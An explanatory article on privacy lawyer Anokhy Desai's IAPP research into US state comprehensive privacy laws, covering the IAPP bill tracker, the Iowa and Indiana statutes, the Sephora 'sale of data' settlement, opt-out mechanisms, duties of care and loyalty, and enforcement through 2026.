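# Anokhy Desai's work on US state privacy laws and AI rules

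## Anokhy Desai's career and the laws Desai followed

Anokhy Desai is a US privacy lawyer who held a research fellowship in 2022 and 2023 at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that trains and certifies privacy staff and publishes research for them. During 2023, the number of US states that had passed a comprehensive privacy law rose from five to twelve. These laws give consumers a broad set of rights over personal data and bind many kinds of business. Desai followed the bills week by week and wrote about several of the new laws as governors signed them.

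### Education and career

Desai studied law at the University of Pittsburgh and was lead executive editor of its *Pittsburgh Journal of Technology Law and Policy*. While in law school, Desai also completed a master's degree in information security policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University. As a student, Desai researched surveillance through cookies, election privacy and the need for a comprehensive federal privacy law, according to the IAPP's profile page, *Anokhy Desai*. Before law school, Desai worked in cybersecurity consulting and information management. The IAPP describes Desai as a recent graduate but gives no year for either degree.

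Desai's Westin Fellowship at the IAPP had begun by October 2022, and most likely in September. The list of past fellows on the IAPP's *Westin Fellowship program* page puts Desai in the 2022-2023 class, alongside Amy Olivero. The oldest item on Desai's profile, an article on children's privacy titled *The future of youth privacy is here*, describes California's signing of a children's design code on 15 September 2022 as recent news. An IAPP white paper from October 2022, *Building the next generation of security and privacy professionals*, carries the byline "IAPP Westin Fellow Anokhy Desai".

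Desai's Westin fellowship had ended by January 2024, when the IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* listed Desai among its contacts as a "Former Westin Fellow". Later fellows took over the IAPP's bill tracking and should be credited for that later work. David Botero is now the named contributor to the IAPP's *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker*. Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, months after Desai's fellowship ended.

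By April 2026 Desai was an associate in the Houston office of Husch Blackwell, a US law firm, and was admitted to practise in Texas and the District of Columbia. The firm's page, *Anokhy Desai*, lists intellectual property as the practice area, with a full biography to come. Public sources don't show what Desai did between the IAPP and the firm, or whether Desai still practises privacy law.

### The IAPP and its readers

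The IAPP is a non-profit founded in 2000. It has more than 90,000 members and has awarded 100,000 certifications, according to its *About* page. Desai holds three of those certifications, in US privacy law, privacy programme management and privacy technology. The association has recently expanded its work to include AI. Newman and Swift (2026) reported in *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit* that the title of its 2026 annual summit was the first to name something besides privacy.

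The fellowship is named after Alan Westin, one of the founding scholars of privacy as a field, and gives people early in their careers a year of research at the IAPP. The association picks two fellows a year from a national pool of law students and practising lawyers, according to the University of North Carolina's law school, which had just had a student selected (Carolina Law, 2026). Fellows work from the Washington office and regularly follow state privacy bills. In Desai's year, this meant checking each week the progress of every comprehensive bill and the core provisions the bills shared, according to the IAPP's news editor in *State privacy dispatch* (Duball, 2023).

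Most of the IAPP's readers work for organisations that have to comply with these laws. The IAPP describes its purpose as supporting professionals who help their organisations manage the risks that come with data. The articles therefore focus more on what a company must do, and by when, than on how much a given law benefits consumers. The piece on children's privacy summarises California's statute as a list of "operational takeaways" for companies, then advises organisations that the law doesn't cover to start adapting anyway. Desai's explainer on web tracking, *The half-baked future of cookies and other tracking technologies*, is for privacy staff outside the advertising industry who "may not know where to start".

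Desai wrote the white paper with Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, the IAPP's managing director in Washington and a former Westin Fellow. They wrote that managers often see privacy departments as overhead and compliance as a low-priority cost, and they advised privacy staff to present their case to the board in terms of the risk of exposed data, lost trust and attention from regulators. The paper also shows how closely the profession's growth depends on legislation. They put the number of qualified privacy professionals at 35,000 five years earlier and the IAPP's own membership at more than 75,000 by 2022, and quoted the association's chief executive, J. Trevor Hughes, linking the growth to "new compliance challenges, seemingly every week". The IAPP calls itself policy neutral, though its members have more work each time a state passes a law.

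Desai's profile lists 21 contributions, including four speaking engagements. The contributions include notes on the new Iowa and Indiana laws, articles on the sale of data and on companies' duty of care, and a 2023 guide to AI model cards, which are short documents describing what an AI model is for and how well it performs. They also include an introduction to the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and a piece on the renewal of Section 702, a US foreign surveillance power. Desai shares credit for two items on health data, one of them about Washington State's My Health, My Data Act, with co-fellow Amy Olivero of the IAPP, whose profile also lists them.

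### Why the states wrote their own laws

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular groups and kinds of data, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, can also act against companies that misuse data. Zweifel-Keegan and Desai cite its action against Twitter, which had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and then used them to target advertising. But during Desai's fellowship, no federal statute gave people general rights over the data that companies hold about them.

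In October 2022, Cho and Busch (2022) noted that members of Congress had introduced comprehensive privacy bills. Their paper, *Online Consumer Data Collection*, came from the research service that advises Congress. The choices they set out included whether a federal law should override state laws and whether it should include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue as well as the government. A year later, in *Beyond Checkboxes*, Mohammed, Baghdasaryan and Moussa (2023) saw federal legislation as still stalled and called 2023 a "momentous year" for state privacy regulation. In *2023 State Landscape Privacy* (2023), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, also attributed the surge in state bills to the impasse in Congress.

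Twelve states had comprehensive laws by the end of 2023. The dates below come from the IAPP's January 2024 report.

| State | Passed | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| California | June 2018; amended November 2020 | January 2020; amendments January 2023 |
| Virginia | March 2021 | January 2023 |
| Colorado | July 2021 | July 2023 |
| Utah | March 2022 | December 2023 |
| Connecticut | May 2022 | July 2023 |
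| Iowa | March 2023 | January 2025 |
| Indiana | May 2023 | January 2026 |
| Tennessee | May 2023 | July 2025 |
| Montana | May 2023 | October 2024 |
| Texas | June 2023 | July 2024 |
| Oregon | June 2023 | July 2024 |
| Delaware | September 2023 | January 2025 |

The right-hand column explains much of the demand for Desai's work. Four states' laws and California's amendments became enforceable during 2023, while legislatures passed seven more laws. Desai and three colleagues discussed the field in the IAPP's online panel *The state of US state privacy legislation* (2023), published on 20 June, when ten states had such laws. Oregon's legislature passed its bill two days later.

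### What a typical law contains

These laws are similar enough that it makes sense to describe a typical one. The fullest short account is *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2024), a report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Francis divides the typical law into five parts: the organisations it covers, the data it covers, individuals' rights, businesses' duties, and enforcement.

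Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, for instance by hosting a customer database. It must follow the controller's instructions, help the controller answer consumers' requests and sign a contract containing the terms the statute requires. Processors have lighter duties because they seldom deal with the public, so they may be unable to give people notice or judge whether a particular use of data is lawful.

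A state's law covers a controller only if it does business in the state or aims products at the state's residents, and also handles the data of enough of them. A common threshold is 100,000 residents, with a lower one, often 25,000, for companies that earn a set share of their revenue from selling data. Thresholds vary by state. By those in the IAPP's report, a retailer that sells no data but keeps marketing profiles on 40,000 people in each of Delaware and Virginia is covered in Delaware, where the threshold is 35,000, but not in Virginia, where it is 100,000. Texas has no numerical threshold and exempts small businesses instead. Utah adds a revenue test of $25 million a year. The laws almost always exempt government bodies, and outside California they exclude data about employees and about people acting for a business.

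Individuals get the right to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, and to take a copy elsewhere. A company may use data for some purposes, including selling it, until the person objects, or opts out. For other uses, typically those involving sensitive data such as health information, it must first get the person's consent, known as an opt-in. Companies must also tell people what they do with data, limit what they collect and keep it secure. The state attorney general enforces the law, and many statutes include a cure period, during which a company can fix a violation before it faces a penalty.

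### The California and Washington models

California moved quickly to pass the first state privacy law of this kind, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. Campaigners withdrew a proposed ballot measure on privacy when the legislature passed this substantially similar bill. According to Francis, the law lacked things that privacy laws elsewhere in the world normally have, including a right to correct errors, risk assessments and extra protection for sensitive data. In 2020, voters added new rights and protections through a second ballot measure, the California Privacy Rights Act, which also created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The attorney general, and later the agency, added extensive regulations.

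The other model comes from the Washington Privacy Act, which legislators in Washington State introduced in 2019 and reintroduced in improved versions in later years. They never passed it, largely because they could not agree on enforcement, above all on a private right of action. In 2021 Virginia became the first state to enact the framework, without a private right to sue. By November 2024 nineteen states had comprehensive laws, eighteen of which followed the Washington framework. Francis estimates that those eighteen laws covered about 106 million people, compared with 39 million under California's.

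Francis suggests that other states passed over California's law because it kept changing, which made it hard to copy. In a footnote, Francis cites reporting by *Politico* for another possible cause, coordinated lobbying for the Washington framework. Both explanations could be true, and Francis does not weigh them against each other.

Under the Washington framework, a company needs consent before it uses sensitive data, whereas in California it may use the data until a consumer tells it to limit that use. Unlike the Washington-style laws, California's also covers data about employees and business contacts and lets individuals sue, though only over data breaches. Much of California's law is in regulations, which the state can revise without a new statute. Most of the other laws do not rely on regulations, though Colorado's was the main exception in Desai's time. California's law also uses the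 term "business" where the others use "controller".

The models overlap more than the count of eighteen to one suggests. Colorado and Connecticut started from the Washington framework and added parts of California's law, including a broader definition of selling data and a duty to honour opt-out signals sent by a browser. States resumed adding to the patchwork of privacy laws in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026). In April 2026, Virginia amended its 2021 law to ban the sale of geolocation data (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Virginia Bans Sale of Geolocation Data*, 2026). Desai's articles describe the statutes as they stood in 2022 and 2023, so a company checking its duties today would need the current text.

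## How the IAPP tracker selects, codes and counts bills

The IAPP's US State Privacy Legislation Tracker is a chart with a row for each comprehensive privacy bill and a column for each right or duty these bills commonly contain. IAPP researchers decide whether a new bill belongs on the chart, read its text to fill in the columns, and update its stage as the legislature acts on it. In February 2023, when Desai was checking the bills each week, 47 state legislatures had opened their sessions and 16 had taken up comprehensive bills, according to Duball.

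### Which bills qualify

*Defining comprehensive*, an IAPP article answering readers' questions about the tracker, explains the three tests. A bill is too narrow in scope if it deals only with certain data, such as health records, or certain people, such as children. It is too narrow in coverage if it applies to a single industry, or if its thresholds are so high that only a handful of companies meet them. It is too narrow in rights if it gives consumers only one or two. The 2024 edition of the chart also lists a bill's purpose as a reason to leave it out, but doesn't define "purpose".

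The IAPP leaves Washington State's My Health, My Data Act out of its tracker because the act regulates only health data. The decision was difficult because the act defines health data so broadly that it might include shopping and search histories, so companies in many industries may have to comply.

Readers outside the United States may find even the laws that pass these tests far from comprehensive, because most exempt smaller businesses, along with data that federal law already regulates. The IAPP says that in American usage "comprehensive" describes a law that protects all consumers in their dealings with larger online companies.

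### How the IAPP marks a bill

The 6 May 2024 edition of the IAPP tracker, *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker 2024* (2024), came out after Desai's fellowship. It has fourteen columns, nine for consumer rights and five for business obligations. The table below lists these columns and their marks for the two laws Desai wrote about in spring 2023.

| Column | What the IAPP looks for | Indiana | Iowa |
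|---|---|---|---|
| Right to access | Consumers can see their data or learn who received it | X | X |
| Right to correct | Consumers can have wrong or outdated data put right | X | |
| Right to delete | Consumers can have their data deleted under certain conditions | X | X |
| Right to opt out of certain processing | Consumers can restrict what a business does with their data | P | |
| Right to portability | Consumers can get their data in a common file format | X | X |
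| Right to opt out of sales | Consumers can stop sales of their data to third parties | X | X |
| Right to opt in for sensitive data processing | A business needs consent before using sensitive data | X | |
| Right against automated decision-making | A business may not leave a decision wholly to a machine | X~ | |
| Private right of action | Consumers can sue for damages | | |
| Opt-in default (requirement age) | A business needs consent to sell data about people under a set age | S/13 | S/13 |
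| Notice/transparency requirement | A business must tell consumers about its data practices | X | X |
| Risk assessments | A business must formally assess privacy or security risks | X | |
| Prohibition on discrimination | A business may not penalise consumers for using their rights | X | X |
| Purpose/processing limitation | A business may use data only for a specific purpose | X | X |

An X means the bill contains the provision, and the other marks qualify it. P means the opt-out applies to profiling and targeted advertising, S refers to sensitive data, and a number gives an age. The tilde marks a right to opt out of certain automated decisions, which is weaker than the ban in the column's definition. The L in California's row marks a private right of action limited to certain violations.

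Some cells require judgement. Iowa's law gives no explicit right to opt out of targeted advertising, but it requires companies that do such advertising to tell consumers how to opt out. Desai's article on the law called this requirement "peculiar". The IAPP left the cell blank.

### Indiana's Senate Bill 5, from committee to signature

State legislatures follow different procedures, which the IAPP reduces to six stages: introduced, in committee, in cross chamber, in cross committee, passed and signed. "Cross chamber" means one house has approved the bill and sent it to the other, where committees consider it again.

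Indiana's Senate Bill 5 moved through these stages quickly. Its sponsor, Senator Liz Brown, presented it to a Senate committee on 26 January 2023 and said it was not meant to keep new businesses out of the market. The full Senate approved it 49 to 0 on 9 February, which moved it to "in cross chamber". Duball thought the House might slow it down because its members had their own privacy bill, but the House approved the Senate's bill 98 to 0. A motion to concur, which settled the final text, passed on 13 April and moved the bill to "passed". Governor Eric Holcomb signed it on 1 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Indiana passes comprehensive privacy law*.

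But a bill's stage is a poor guide to its chances. A similar Indiana bill came within one floor vote of passing in 2022 and then failed.

### Desai's articles on the Iowa and Indiana laws

Desai wrote a longer account of each law once it had passed. Desai's Iowa article for the IAPP (2023) dates that law to 29 March, but Bloomberg Law's *Iowa Adds to Consumer Privacy Patchwork With New State Law* (2023) gives 28 March as the day the governor signed it. The law uses the common thresholds, covering companies that handle data on at least 100,000 residents (about 3% of Iowa's population), or at least 25,000 if they earn more than half their gross revenue from selling data. Companies had 21 months to comply.

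Much of the article concerns what Iowa's law leaves out. Consumers can't demand corrections, and they can delete only data they supplied. A company may use sensitive data without consent if it gives notice and a chance to opt out, and it doesn't have to do risk assessments. It has 90 days to answer a consumer's request. If it breaks the law, it gets another 90 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation. Bloomberg Law reported that some privacy advocates considered the law weaker than the five before it.

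Desai thought Iowa had set a precedent for states where worries about the cost to business had defeated earlier bills. The other six states that passed laws in 2023 did not follow Iowa's example. On the 2024 chart, each of those six has thirteen marks, while Iowa has eight.

Indiana used the same two size thresholds as Iowa but gave companies 32 months to comply, until January 2026. Its law exempts non-profits, universities, public utilities and financial institutions, and has an exception for licensed riverboat casinos that use facial recognition. Consumers can correct their data and opt out of targeted advertising, and companies need consent to use sensitive data. In an IAPP article on the Indiana law, Desai wrote that companies already complying with the similar laws of Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia should not expect "a major compliance overhaul".

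That judgement looks sound for those companies, because Indiana's law is mostly looser where it differs. For instance, unlike Colorado and Connecticut, Indiana doesn't require companies to let people withdraw their consent. But a company new to such laws would have far more to do. It would need a privacy notice, a way to receive and verify opt-out requests, contracts with its processors, and assessments of any risky use of data after 31 December 2025.

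Desai wrote that Indiana's bill had started closer to European and Californian law, and that legislators and businesses together moved it towards Virginia's. Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which both campaign for stronger privacy protection, opposed the Indiana proposals, according to Baker McKenzie.

### How many bills become law

The IAPP's January 2024 report on the 2023 legislative session is the closest thing to a year-end review with Desai's name on it. It lists Desai as one of four contacts, alongside Andrew Folks, who was then a Westin Fellow, Müge Fazlioglu and Joe Jones. Desai can't be credited as sole author because the report doesn't show who wrote which part.

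The report counts the bills from each year since 2018. The shares below are calculated from its figures, and the 2024 row uses the IAPP's report on the following session.

| Year | Bills considered | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2019 | 15 (text) or 16 (chart) | 0 | 0% |
| 2020 | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| 2021 | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 2022 | 59 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 54 (text) or 59 (chart) | 7 | 13% or 12% |
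| 2024 | 41 | 7 | 17% |

For 2023, the report gives 54 bills in its text and 59 in its chart. The IAPP used 59 again in its next report, though it may have reused the old chart. The share enacted roughly quadrupled from 2022 on either figure. The report also states that the number of bills had risen every year since 2018, but the number fell in 2023 by the text's figures and stayed level by the chart's. The surge in new laws came from legislatures passing a larger share of bills, and in 2024 they again passed seven, out of fewer bills.

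These shares are only a rough measure of a bill's chances. Legislators often introduce the same text in both houses, and the chart gives each companion bill its own row even though only one can become law. New York had nine active bills on the May 2024 chart. Some bills also take more than a year to become law, so a law may count towards a later year than the one in which the bill first appeared. New Jersey's governor, for example, signed a bill from the 2022 session in January 2024. The one success in 2020 was California's ballot measure, not a bill.

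### Whether Florida counts

The number of laws passed in 2023 depends on whether Florida's is counted. In June of that year, the state enacted its Digital Bill of Rights, which gives consumers many of the usual rights but defines a controller very narrowly. To qualify as one, a company must have more than $1 billion in global annual revenue. It must also earn at least half its revenue from online advertising, operate a smart speaker with a voice assistant, or run an app store with at least 250,000 apps.

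The IAPP leaves Florida's law out because so few companies meet its conditions. Florida's revenue threshold is $1 billion, compared with $25 million in California and Utah. The IAPP accepts that parts of Florida's law reach further, including a requirement to get consent before selling sensitive data, but does not think they make the law comprehensive.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, takes the wider view and counted eight new laws, including Florida's, in its review of the year's legislation (BSA, 2023). The IAPP also published BSA's reasoning in *U.S. states leverage existing models of privacy legislation* (2023). BSA groups laws by their structure and protections, and by those criteria Florida's belongs with Virginia's. Both have the same core rights, separate duties for controllers and processors, and enforcement by the attorney general.

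Another argument is the law's practical reach. The National Law Review pointed out that Florida's law binds processors of any size and will affect smaller businesses that use the big platforms' advertising tools.

The IAPP and BSA disagree over whether "comprehensive" describes what a law contains or how many companies it binds. The IAPP's definition suits its members, who mostly want to know whether their own organisation has to comply. BSA's is more useful to someone studying how legislatures copy each other's bills. Of seven other trackers that the IAPP sampled, four left Florida out and three, including Bloomberg's, counted it.

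Including Florida changes other totals too. The IAPP's session report finds that two states, California and Colorado, let officials write privacy regulations, while BSA finds three. Adding Florida changes the party balance only slightly. Another IAPP review of the year (2023) noted that Republicans controlled five of the seven states with new laws, or six of eight with Florida.

### Differences the chart doesn't record

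The May 2024 chart lists sixteen laws, and eleven of them, including Colorado's, Indiana's and Virginia's, have identical marks. Yet BSA, comparing the same statutes, put Colorado's law in a stronger class than the other two. Colorado requires consent for the sale of children's data and makes businesses honour opt-out signals from browsers, but the IAPP's chart has no column that separates states on either point.

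A right marked with an X may also have limits that the X doesn't show. Indiana and Colorado both have an X for the right to correct, but Indiana's right applies only to data that the consumer provided. According to the IAPP's report on the 2024 session, limits of this kind generally exempt information a business has inferred. If a retailer in Indiana wrongly infers from a customer's purchases that they are pregnant, the customer might not be able to make the retailer correct the record. Indiana companies can also answer a request for access with a "representative summary" instead of a copy of the data.

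The chart shows little about which companies a law applies to. Texas and Tennessee have identical rows, but Texas sets no minimum number of consumers, while Tennessee sets a minimum of 175,000.

The chart has only one column on enforcement, for the private right of action, and it is blank in most rows. The chart would therefore not have shown a change to Indiana's bill that substantially benefited business. In February 2023 Duball reported that the bill would let companies fix violations without penalty only until 2028. According to Desai's article, the law Holcomb signed has no such end date, so companies keep their 30-day cure period indefinitely.

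The advocacy groups EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund have tried to measure the laws' strength directly by grading them. Of the 19 states they assessed in 2025, eight received an F and none received an A, according to EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026). The IAPP's chart, however, shows mostly full rows for many of the same states. EPIC campaigns for stricter laws, and a business group would probably give different grades.

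The IAPP covers some of these gaps in its session reports, which compare thresholds and exemptions, and in articles like Desai's, which explain the limits on each right. The chart is best for quickly finding which bills exist and what kinds of provisions they contain.

### The tracker in 2026

Botero is the tracker's current contributor, and the chart still has fourteen provisions. The IAPP publishes the chart with a map and a directory of enacted laws, and asks readers to email if they notice a missing bill. It keeps a separate tracker for state AI bills.

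The IAPP's count was 19 states after the 2024 session and stayed at 19 in 2025. *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025* (Fazlioglu, 2025) reports that eight states amended their existing laws that year. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws in 2026. Vermont's governor signed the last of these on 16 June, bringing the total to 23, LaCasse reported for the IAPP in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. CCIA's total was also 23 on 13 November, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026).

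There is still confusion over whether to count Florida. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) includes it and counts 24 states. Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) lists Vermont as the 24th state.

Journalists and legislators use the IAPP's work. Although LexisNexis sells its own bill-tracking service, Brian Joseph took the figure of 23 from the IAPP for LexisNexis' *Consumer privacy remains focus for state legislators*, and noted that it excluded Florida. Joseph also used the tracker to identify states that might pass laws next. At the end of June, bills in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had crossed to the second chamber, and bills in Michigan and North Carolina were in committee.

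A Wyoming legislative committee's papers include the chart of 6 May 2024, in a file dated two weeks later. The legislature's website also has the session report that names Desai. It is unclear how much weight legislators gave either document. Wyoming is not among the 23 states with a comprehensive privacy law.

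## Data sales, opt-outs and the duty of care

A right to stop data sales depends on what counts as a sale. Desai examined that question in *The Alignment Problem with "Sale of Data"*, a white paper that the IAPP published in December 2022. The alignment problem in the title is the lack of agreement among companies, industries and regulators about what selling data means and how to comply with the rules on it, and is unrelated to AI alignment.

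The IAPP's page for the paper, *The alignment problem with sale of data*, credits Desai alone. It also lists Desai as an associate for "Privacy, Cybersecurity and AI" at Husch Blackwell, which suggests that Desai still practises privacy law.

### The Sephora settlement

On 24 August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that the cosmetics retailer Sephora would pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had broken the California Consumer Privacy Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this was the attorney general's first fine under the law.

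Sephora had allowed other companies to put tracking software on its website and in its app. According to the California Attorney General, these companies could build profiles of shoppers from the make of their computer, their precise location, and the eyeliner or prenatal vitamins in their shopping cart. In return, Sephora got free or discounted analytics and advertising benefits, according to the complaint, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) quotes. The attorney general considered this a sale because California's definition covers data passed on for anything of value.

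The complaint also alleged that Sephora had not told customers it sold their data, had no "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, ignored opt-out signals from browsers, and failed to fix these problems within 30 days of a warning. In an email reported by Courthouse News, a Sephora spokesperson replied that the law does not use "sale" in its traditional sense and that the term covers the common practice of using cookies. That is a fair description of the law, and it explains why the case worried other companies, since many online retailers used similar trackers without thinking they were selling data.

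Under the settlement, Sephora had to disclose its data sales, honour opt-outs, revise its contracts and report to the attorney general for two years. Bonta also sent warnings to other businesses that day. They had 30 days to fix any violation, a period the law guaranteed until 1 January 2023.

### When passing on data counts as a sale

In California, a company sells data when it passes the data to a third party in exchange for something of value. Passing the same data to a service provider, which may use it only for the company's purposes, is not a sale. Whether the recipient counts as a service provider depends largely on its contract with the company.

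If a shoe shop sends records of its visitors' browsing to an analytics company, whether it has sold the data depends on the contract. There is no sale if the contract limits the company to writing reports for the shop. The shop has sold the data if it gets a discount for letting the company also use the records to improve the advertising profiles it offers other clients, even if the software and records are identical. According to the complaint, part of Sephora's mistake was that it lacked the contracts that would have made its trackers' owners service providers.

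California's amendments of January 2023 added a second category, "sharing". A company shares data when it gives the data to a third party for advertising based on people's activity across different companies' sites, whether or not it gets anything in return. Regulators therefore no longer need to prove in such cases that the company received something of value.

### Where opt-outs fail

Californians can opt out by clicking a link on each site or by turning on the Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal that tells every website they visit not to sell their data. The browser can send it as a header field, a line of text included with each page request. Businesses must treat the signal like a click on the link. In 2022 some lawyers still had doubts about this requirement. The law blog Inside Privacy noted that Bonta's announcement did not acknowledge open questions about GPC's status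 under California's amended law.

For an opt-out to work, the website has to detect it, stop trackers from passing data to third parties, tell companies further along the chain, and remember the choice. An advertising technology lawyer told Desai that most software remembered the choice by storing a "do not sell" cookie in the user's browser. If users later cleared their cookies, they erased the opt-out too, and the site could start selling their data again. The lawyer doubted that this met California's rules, because users had to keep checking that their opt-outs were still in place.

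GPC is less vulnerable to this problem because the browser repeats the signal on every visit. But a browser sends the signal only if the person has turned it on there, so the website has to link it to an account before the signal can protect the same person on another device.

Notifying other companies was also difficult. Two more interviewees said that companies that had checked their systems had yet to find a standard way to notify others. Because of their budgets or the way they managed their databases, some companies found individual opt-outs so hard to process that they treated an opt-out as a request to delete the person's data. This stops the sale, but it could also delete records that customers wanted the company to keep.

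### What companies told Desai

The IAPP's research centre interviewed privacy professionals in ten industries, including retail, social media and fraud prevention, about how their organisations had responded to the Sephora case. All described reviewing and updating contracts as one of their main solutions. They also agreed that turning a third party into a service provider took little or no time, because most of the companies they dealt with had already accepted the necessary terms.

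Three lawyers reported minor trouble with vendors that had more bargaining power. A partner at a privacy law firm said some vendors resist because they gain more from using the data freely than from keeping the customer. The customer may then have to end a long relationship and look for another vendor.

Interviewees in retail and advertising technology complained that law firms and software companies were pressing executives to buy complete compliance overhauls. They thought reviewing existing contracts and tracing where data went was more important. One in-house lawyer had saved money by reusing contract terms the company already had for EU law.

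The interviewees split over whether to redefine "sale of data". One group had no strong view and accepted that legislators had widened the rules to protect consumers. The other wanted the statute to keep "selling" and "sharing" separate and to state which activities could involve either. Lawyers in that group wanted something they could explain more easily to executives who knew little about privacy.

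Fraud-prevention companies detect stolen cards and counterfeit IDs by combining records from many sources, which California's law generally bars service providers from doing. The law allows exceptions for purposes that regulations define, but two lawyers told Desai that the draft regulations did not clearly propose any. Without an exception, a fraud-prevention company might not qualify as a service provider, and the law could treat its clients as selling data to it.

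The attorney general alleged that other companies could learn that Sephora shoppers were buying prenatal vitamins, even after the shoppers had used their browsers to tell Sephora not to sell their data. Those allegations are hard to reconcile with one retail interviewee's view that the case was "just about a compliance error" and had little to do with privacy rights.

The study is a useful record of how privacy staff reasoned in late 2022, but it can't show how common any practice was. Desai doesn't give the number of interviews, so "all respondents" could mean ten people or fifty. The interviewees are anonymous and represent only companies and their lawyers. They had a reason to describe their employers as compliant, and Desai reports no tests of the companies' websites.

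### Seven duties that amount to care

In 2023 the IAPP published *Addressing the duty of care in state privacy laws*, which covers everything the laws require of companies, not just their rules on data sales. Desai shares the credit with Sam Castic, a partner at the law firm Hintze Law and former head of privacy at the retailer Nordstrom, as both their IAPP profiles list the article.

Desai and Castic argue that the state laws, twelve at the time, together impose a duty of care on companies that handle personal data. They base this on seven kinds of requirement.

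| Requirement | What companies must do | How many of the laws include it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection assessments | Record and weigh the risks of certain uses of data before starting them | Many |
| Interface design | Avoid "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people's choices | Many |
| Data minimisation | Collect only what they need for the stated purpose | Most |
| Vendor oversight | Sign contracts with set terms, including rights to audit the vendor | Typical |
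| Consents and opt-outs | Get consent for some uses and honour objections to others | Some for consent, many for opt-outs |
| De-identified data | Follow set procedures before treating data as no longer personal | Many |
| Safeguards | Protect data by technical, physical and organisational means | Most |

Assessments come closest to a general standard of care. Before a company sells data, targets advertising, uses sensitive data or does certain kinds of profiling, it must identify the risks and judge whether its safeguards reduce them enough. For example, a pharmacy chain that wanted to sell purchase records would have to consider that buyers could infer customers' illnesses. It might then remove some products from the records or drop the plan. Colorado's regulations require all the relevant departments of a company to take part in the assessment, and regulators can ask to see the result.

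Under California's regulations, a company that never uses its right to audit a vendor may become responsible for the vendor's violations.

The article works well as advice, because a company that treats these duties as separate legal tasks will probably do them badly. An opt-out, for instance, needs lawyers to write the contract and engineers to make the button work. The argument is weaker as a statement of law. A duty of care is normally a general obligation to act reasonably, which can apply even where no specific rule does. Desai and Castic cite only Colorado's law as using the phrase, and there it refers to safeguards. They also acknowledge that no state expressly requires a company-wide privacy programme.

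The duties vary by state too, and Iowa doesn't require assessments. Tennessee goes furthest in rewarding general good practice. A company accused of a violation there can defend itself by showing that its privacy programme follows the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework or a comparable one.

### Care and loyalty

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog think rules like these are not enough, even in combination. In Desai and Castic's summary of their view, US privacy law requires companies not to lie to consumers or harm them, and to follow a standard set of fair information practices. Richards and Hartzog would add a duty of loyalty, requiring companies to use personal data in the consumer's best interests. They borrow the idea from business law, where directors must put the company and its shareholders before themselves.

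A company can be careful with data and still use it against the customer. For example, a shopping app might secure its records, assess the risks and honour every opt-out, but still use a customer's browsing history to work out when they are most likely to overspend. The app could meet most of the seven duties and clearly fail a duty of loyalty.

Desai and Castic don't dispute this. They write that no state had gone as far as imposing a duty of loyalty and that companies were unlikely to adopt one voluntarily. They also advise each company to set its own risk tolerance. That advice makes sense for a company trying to comply with existing laws, but under a duty of loyalty the consumer's interests would determine how much risk is acceptable.

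The line between the duties of care and loyalty is less clear than their names suggest. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a failed federal bill of 2022, put data minimisation under "Duty of Loyalty", while Desai and Castic count it as care when state laws require it. Most state laws let a company collect what it needs for a stated purpose of its own choosing, whereas the federal bill would have limited collection to what the company reasonably needed to provide the product or service the person had requested. A state could therefore move some way towards a duty of loyalty by replacing its test with the federal bill's.

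A New York bill would have gone further, requiring companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to their own (BenefitsPRO, 2020). New York still has no comprehensive privacy law.

Critics doubt that such broad duties are workable, partly because it is unclear who would owe them. Wilson and Reid, in *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, propose that all controllers should owe them, and that courts should presume a company is a controller unless it proves otherwise. The duties could also conflict with directors' existing duty to shareholders, since some uses of data that harm customers are profitable. Wilson and Reid also criticise the state laws for leaving enforcement almost entirely to attorneys general. A duty of loyalty would have the same weakness unless it came with a right to sue.

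### Enforcement and new rules since 2022

California continues to interpret "sale" broadly. In a 2024 case against the food delivery company DoorDash, the state's Attorney General treated membership in a marketing cooperative as a sale. In such a cooperative, businesses contribute customer data for the chance to advertise to each other's customers.

Recent cases have mostly concerned opt-outs that look right but don't work. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* describes the most common violation as a link or form that isn't connected to the trackers sending out the data. According to *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), from CalPrivacy (formerly the California Privacy Protection Agency), the shipping company FedEx had a request form that did not apply to trackers and cookie controls that did not work properly, and it ignored browser signals.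 In November 2026 the agency fined FedEx $2.975 million and ordered it to list its trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter, which makes the kind of care that Desai and Castic described a set of specific, scheduled tasks.

Disney applied Global Privacy Control (GPC) opt-out signals only to the device that sent them, even when the customer was logged in to an account, according to Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* puts the February 2026 settlement at $2.75 million. In October, Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app gave users no way to opt out of data sales, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

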